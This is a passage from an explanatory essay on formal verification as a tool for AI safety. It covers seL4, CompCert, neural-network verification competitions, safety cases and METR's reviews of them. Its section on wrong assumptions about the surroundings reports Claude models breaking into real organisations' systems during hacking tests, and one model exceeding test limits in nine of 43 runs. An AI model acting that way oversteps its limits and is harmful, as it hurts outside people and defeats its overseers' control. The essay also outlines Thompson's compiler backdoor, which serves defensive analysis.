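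The team finished the main proof in 2009. According to seL4's website, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing and use since then. People have found defects in versions that the proof doesn't cover, such as the multicore version, and small ones in the unverified parts of verified versions, including the code that starts the machine. All of this code came from the same project, so the difference is good evidence that the proof prevented errors.

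CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine code. Xavier Leroy, its main author, reported in 2009 that it consisted of about 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about three person-years. It has been proved that any machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program allows, as long as the source does nothing that the C language leaves undefined. So if somebody proves that the agent's C source obeys the spending limit, the compiled program obeys it too. If the agent's programmer forgot the test `amount > 0`, the compiled program will also lack it.

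### Neural networks in the 2026 competition

No trained network has a specification as complete as seL4's, so researchers prove narrower properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition in which they compare their tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it reaches no verdict.

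The winner, α,β-CROWN, tracks ranges of values through the network and splits the problem into cases when the ranges become too wide. In the main part of the competition it produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, with one recorded error. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Size | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 300 units, 5 inputs | If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict |
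| A filter for questions to a chatbot | 128 hidden units, 30 inputs | Every point in a given region gets the label "positive" |
| Two small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | An image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | An image keeps its label if certain pixels change slightly |

Tools for verifying ACAS Xu have become faster. The first ones took anywhere from seconds to days for each property, and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes.

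VGG16 has far more parameters than the other networks in the table, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. Many of the network's units then stay on or stay off whatever the pixel's value, so a proof has fewer cases to consider. A proof about all the images VGG16 might receive would not have this simplification.

Even the best tools can fail on small networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them easy to verify, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them. On one set of images, widening the network made it slightly more accurate but considerably harder to verify. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images whose correct label the tool could prove stable fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and timeouts more than doubled, from 6.6%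 to 14.3%.

The properties also cover only part of what users care about. The chatbot filter is meant to recognise questions such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property concerns a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box. A proof about ACAS Xu covers the advice it gives in a given situation, but not whether two aircraft will collide over the next minute. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition that addresses questions about what happens over time by combining the network with equations for the system it controls.

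The tools themselves need checking. Organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, and some errors may go unrecorded. The fourth-placed tool had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and an unfinished first-time entry had 955. To catch more errors, some contestants contributed networks with hidden counterexamples, or networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions. Ladner and colleagues say the long-term aim is to require a checkable proof with each claim that a property holds, as proof-carrying code does.

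Most of the tools reason about exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its results, and the outcome can depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. An input very close to the boundary can therefore violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 rules made the results reproducible by fixing one version of the software that runs the networks as the reference, but a proof about exact arithmetic still doesn't automatically apply to the network on the owner's hardware.

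### Explanations that become proofs

The competition's tools treat a network as plain arithmetic. Another approach is to first find out how the network works, then use that understanding to shorten the proof. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, and tried 102 proof strategies on 151 of these transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds on its performance.

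Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used the same method on networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network can receive 14,400 pairs, and for each it has to name the single rearrangement with the same effect. The proof works as follows:

1. A researcher's explanation of the network supplies an idealised version of it.
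2. For each pair, a program calculates by how much the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the difference is too small to change the winner, the real network must be right about that pair. Counting these pairs gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

A bad explanation makes the guarantee weak but never false, so an inspector can accept explanations from anybody, including the agent under inspection. Computing the guarantee took a third of the time needed to try every pair, and the guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Explanations from two earlier papers gave no useful guarantee. Deriving a useful guarantee from an explanation is a demanding test of whether somebody understands a network, but these networks were small enough to check exhaustively. Gross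 and colleagues found that small unexplained errors add up from one step of the proof to the next, which is a serious obstacle for larger networks.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verification to find a circuit, a small part of a network that does the same job as the whole. The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found the usual way, by comparing outputs on a sample of inputs, could stop matching the network after even a tiny change to an input. So far the method works on the fairly small image networks that verification researchers normally use.

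For language models, researchers have obtained statistical guarantees instead. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests claims about which parts of a model carry a piece of information by copying the activity of those parts from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If each experiment yields *D* units of evidence on average against the nearest false alternative, certifying a claim with error probability α takes at least log(1/α)/*D* experiments on average. For α = 5% and *D* = 0.01, that is about 300.

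Researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Two of the models recalled a set of facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed two components and the other needed three, a difference their answers did not reveal. The certificates have a small, known probability of being wrong. They also depend on the prompts used in the experiments, so they don't cover every prompt an attacker might write.

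### What AI has done to the cost of proof

At seL4's rate of twelve person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying a million lines would take 1,600 person-years. The labor required has been the main practical objection to formal verification, and AI is reducing it quickly.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, used 12,504 formal specifications to measure how often language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. Models available in 2025 succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, where the model only had to complete the proof, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Most of these programs were short, and the models did not have to work out what the specification should be.

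By 2026, AI systems were writing much larger proofs. AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs described in the previous section, which are about programs that read each other's code. These proofs are nearly as long as the original seL4 proof, though a theory about short programs is simpler than a kernel that has to control hardware.

Mathematics has changed in a similar way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). Readers had to check the others in the ordinary way. Even when a manuscript came with proof code, they still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the result in the manuscript.

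AI also writes verification tools. Vibecheck, which came second in the neural network competition, was "vibe-coded", meaning that its developers described what they wanted and an AI wrote the code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no recorded errors. But nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, so relying on its verdicts means trusting AI-written code. Users wouldn't have to trust that code if Vibecheck also produced proofs that a small checker could verify.

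### Bugs outside the proof

Proofs that take less work still need a correct specification and correct assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that spread their work over several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocols to the operating system and the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. One proof, for example, relied on the assumption that a message never arrives twice, but the system sent messages by a method that doesn't guarantee this.

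CompCert's testers found a similar pattern. Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, to find compilers that translated them wrongly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they reported hundreds of bugs in other compilers. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and, according to seL4's website, found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler.

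They did find errors in the parts of CompCert that its proof didn't cover. In one case, CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The proof was valid, but CompCert's formal description of the processor had left out this limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction. If that program had not checked, a verified compiler could have produced faulty software.

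seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong with the kernel. The proofs take for granted that the assembly code is right, that 1,200 lines of start-up code have prepared the machine correctly, and that the hardware works as its manual describes. They also assume that no other device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A badly programmed card could overwrite `spent` even if `choose` has no permission to. The proof of confidentiality leaves out timing, so a program might still reveal a secret by how long it takes to respond.

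seL4's developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof. A short list of assumptions still makes an inspector's job much easier, because the inspector can examine each one separately instead of searching the whole kernel for mistakes, though a hostile author would concentrate on the same assumptions.

### A wrong description of the surroundings

A specification for an agent usually has to mention things outside the computer, which are harder to describe than a processor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a basic assumption about an agent's surroundings can be false. In four tests of hacking ability, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

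Nobody had tried to prove these tests safe. Even if somebody had validly proved that a model could affect only the simulated network, assuming that the test environment had no outside connection, the model could still have broken into a real company.

Anthropic also had trouble finding out afterwards where the assumption had failed. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts of other tests in which Claude had access, and one of those contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious.

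A correct description of the surroundings would not have been enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

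A small program outside the model could have enforced a rule that the test computers exchange data only with each other. This would have prevented the four incidents whatever the model believed, as long as every connection passed through that program.

### The code that actually runs

A proof about an agent's source code is useful only if the machine runs that code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can break this link without leaving a trace in any source code:

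1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Compile this dishonest compiler and install it, then remove both changes from its source code.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong. If they recompile the compiler from its clean source, the installed version puts both changes back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

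David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the final file should match it exactly. The test works unless the second compiler contains a matching trick. For seL4 on some processors, automatic tools avoid the problem more directly by comparing the finished machine code with the C code. An inspector can also avoid it for an agent by requiring a proof about the machine code, as Necula and Lee did with their packet filters.

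Thompson warned that the same trick could work at lower levels, including a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect. A verifier always has to trust some part of the machine on other grounds, such as who made it.

If the agent runs on its owner's computer, the inspector also has to know which machine code is loaded there. Remote attestation can provide this information, but it relies on a secret key inside the processor. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract such keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines by watching the traffic between processor and memory. Anyone with a stolen key can sign a false description of the loaded code.

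The attack needs physical access, so attestation remains useful against someone who has only broken into the machine over a network. It is weaker against a dishonest owner, who has that access. To guard against this, an inspector could run the agent on their own hardware or have a third party run it.

### Should advanced AI come with proofs?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only if it provably meets their requirements. Their main reason is that no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible, but training an AI to behave well may leave weaknesses that a more intelligent system can find. They expected AI to do most of the work itself, by finding proofs that a simple program can check. It might also extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code,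 which is easier to verify.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a certain harm is below one in a million.

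Andrew Dickson replied to both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst dangers from AI are physical, and that the systems involved are too complicated to model accurately enough. For example, we can prove that a machine that makes DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list of dangerous viruses, but we don't have a model of human biology that we could use to determine whether an arbitrary new sequence is dangerous. Dickson also doubted that AI would solve these problems before it became dangerous itself.

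People who verify software accept the first point. According to seL4, there will always be some assumptions about the physical world that only other methods can support. The disagreement is over how much a proof is worth when it depends on such assumptions.

David Manheim answered Dickson with the example of self-driving cars. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, published exact rules for driving without causing an accident. One rule sets the distance to keep from the car in front. If both cars are travelling at speed *v*, and the car behind doesn't accelerate before it starts to brake, the distance is

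*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*f*,

where *t* is the time the car behind takes to react, *b* is the weakest braking it might manage and *f* is the strongest braking the car in front might manage. At 30 metres a second, with a one-second reaction and braking of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, this gives 30 + 75 − 56.25, or about 49 metres. A car that keeps this distance can always stop in time, whatever software is driving it.

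On a patch of ice, the car behind might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It would then need about 124 metres, and the guarantee for 49 metres would not hold. But engineers can see from the proof that the guarantee depends on this braking rate, which accident statistics alone would not show them, and they can have the car increase its distance when a sensor detects ice. The rule is also limited in scope, since a car that obeys it can still be hit from the side.

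This reply is convincing when a few measurable quantities determine whether an action is safe. It doesn't answer Dickson's objection about biology, or about an agent that can harm people by persuading them. For these cases, an inspector could require a much cruder specification, such as allowing a DNA machine to make only sequences from an approved list. It is easy to prove that a machine meets this specification, but the restriction would stop researchers from making anything new.

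The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started in 2024 to develop this approach. Since then, the verifier has improved more than the other parts of the framework because AI systems can now write long proofs, so Dickson was too pessimistic about this kind of help. Methods for specifying harm and modelling human society have not advanced comparably. The approach is therefore most promising for agents with narrow powers and for the ordinary software that surrounds an AI.

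### Safety cases in practice

Developers of the most capable models currently support their claims of safety with tests, monitoring and argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such a case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can keep hidden, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

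Anthropic supports the second of these claims with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. An inspector can't check this case step by step like a proof, because reasonable people may disagree about how strongly each piece of evidence supports the conclusion. The company lists reasons the argument might fail, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

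The evaluation organisation METR examined this part of the company's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

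That reason will stop applying as models improve, unlike the proof of the payment agent's spending limit.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a good reason to want more disclosure.

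METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public information. It concerns the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with good access, METR and Anthropic could disagree, on similar evidence, about whether the models had passed a defined limit.

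Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. An outsider can confirm a claim such as "never sends more than $1,000 in all", but nobody has yet written an equally exact statement of what it would mean for a general-purpose model to stay under human control.
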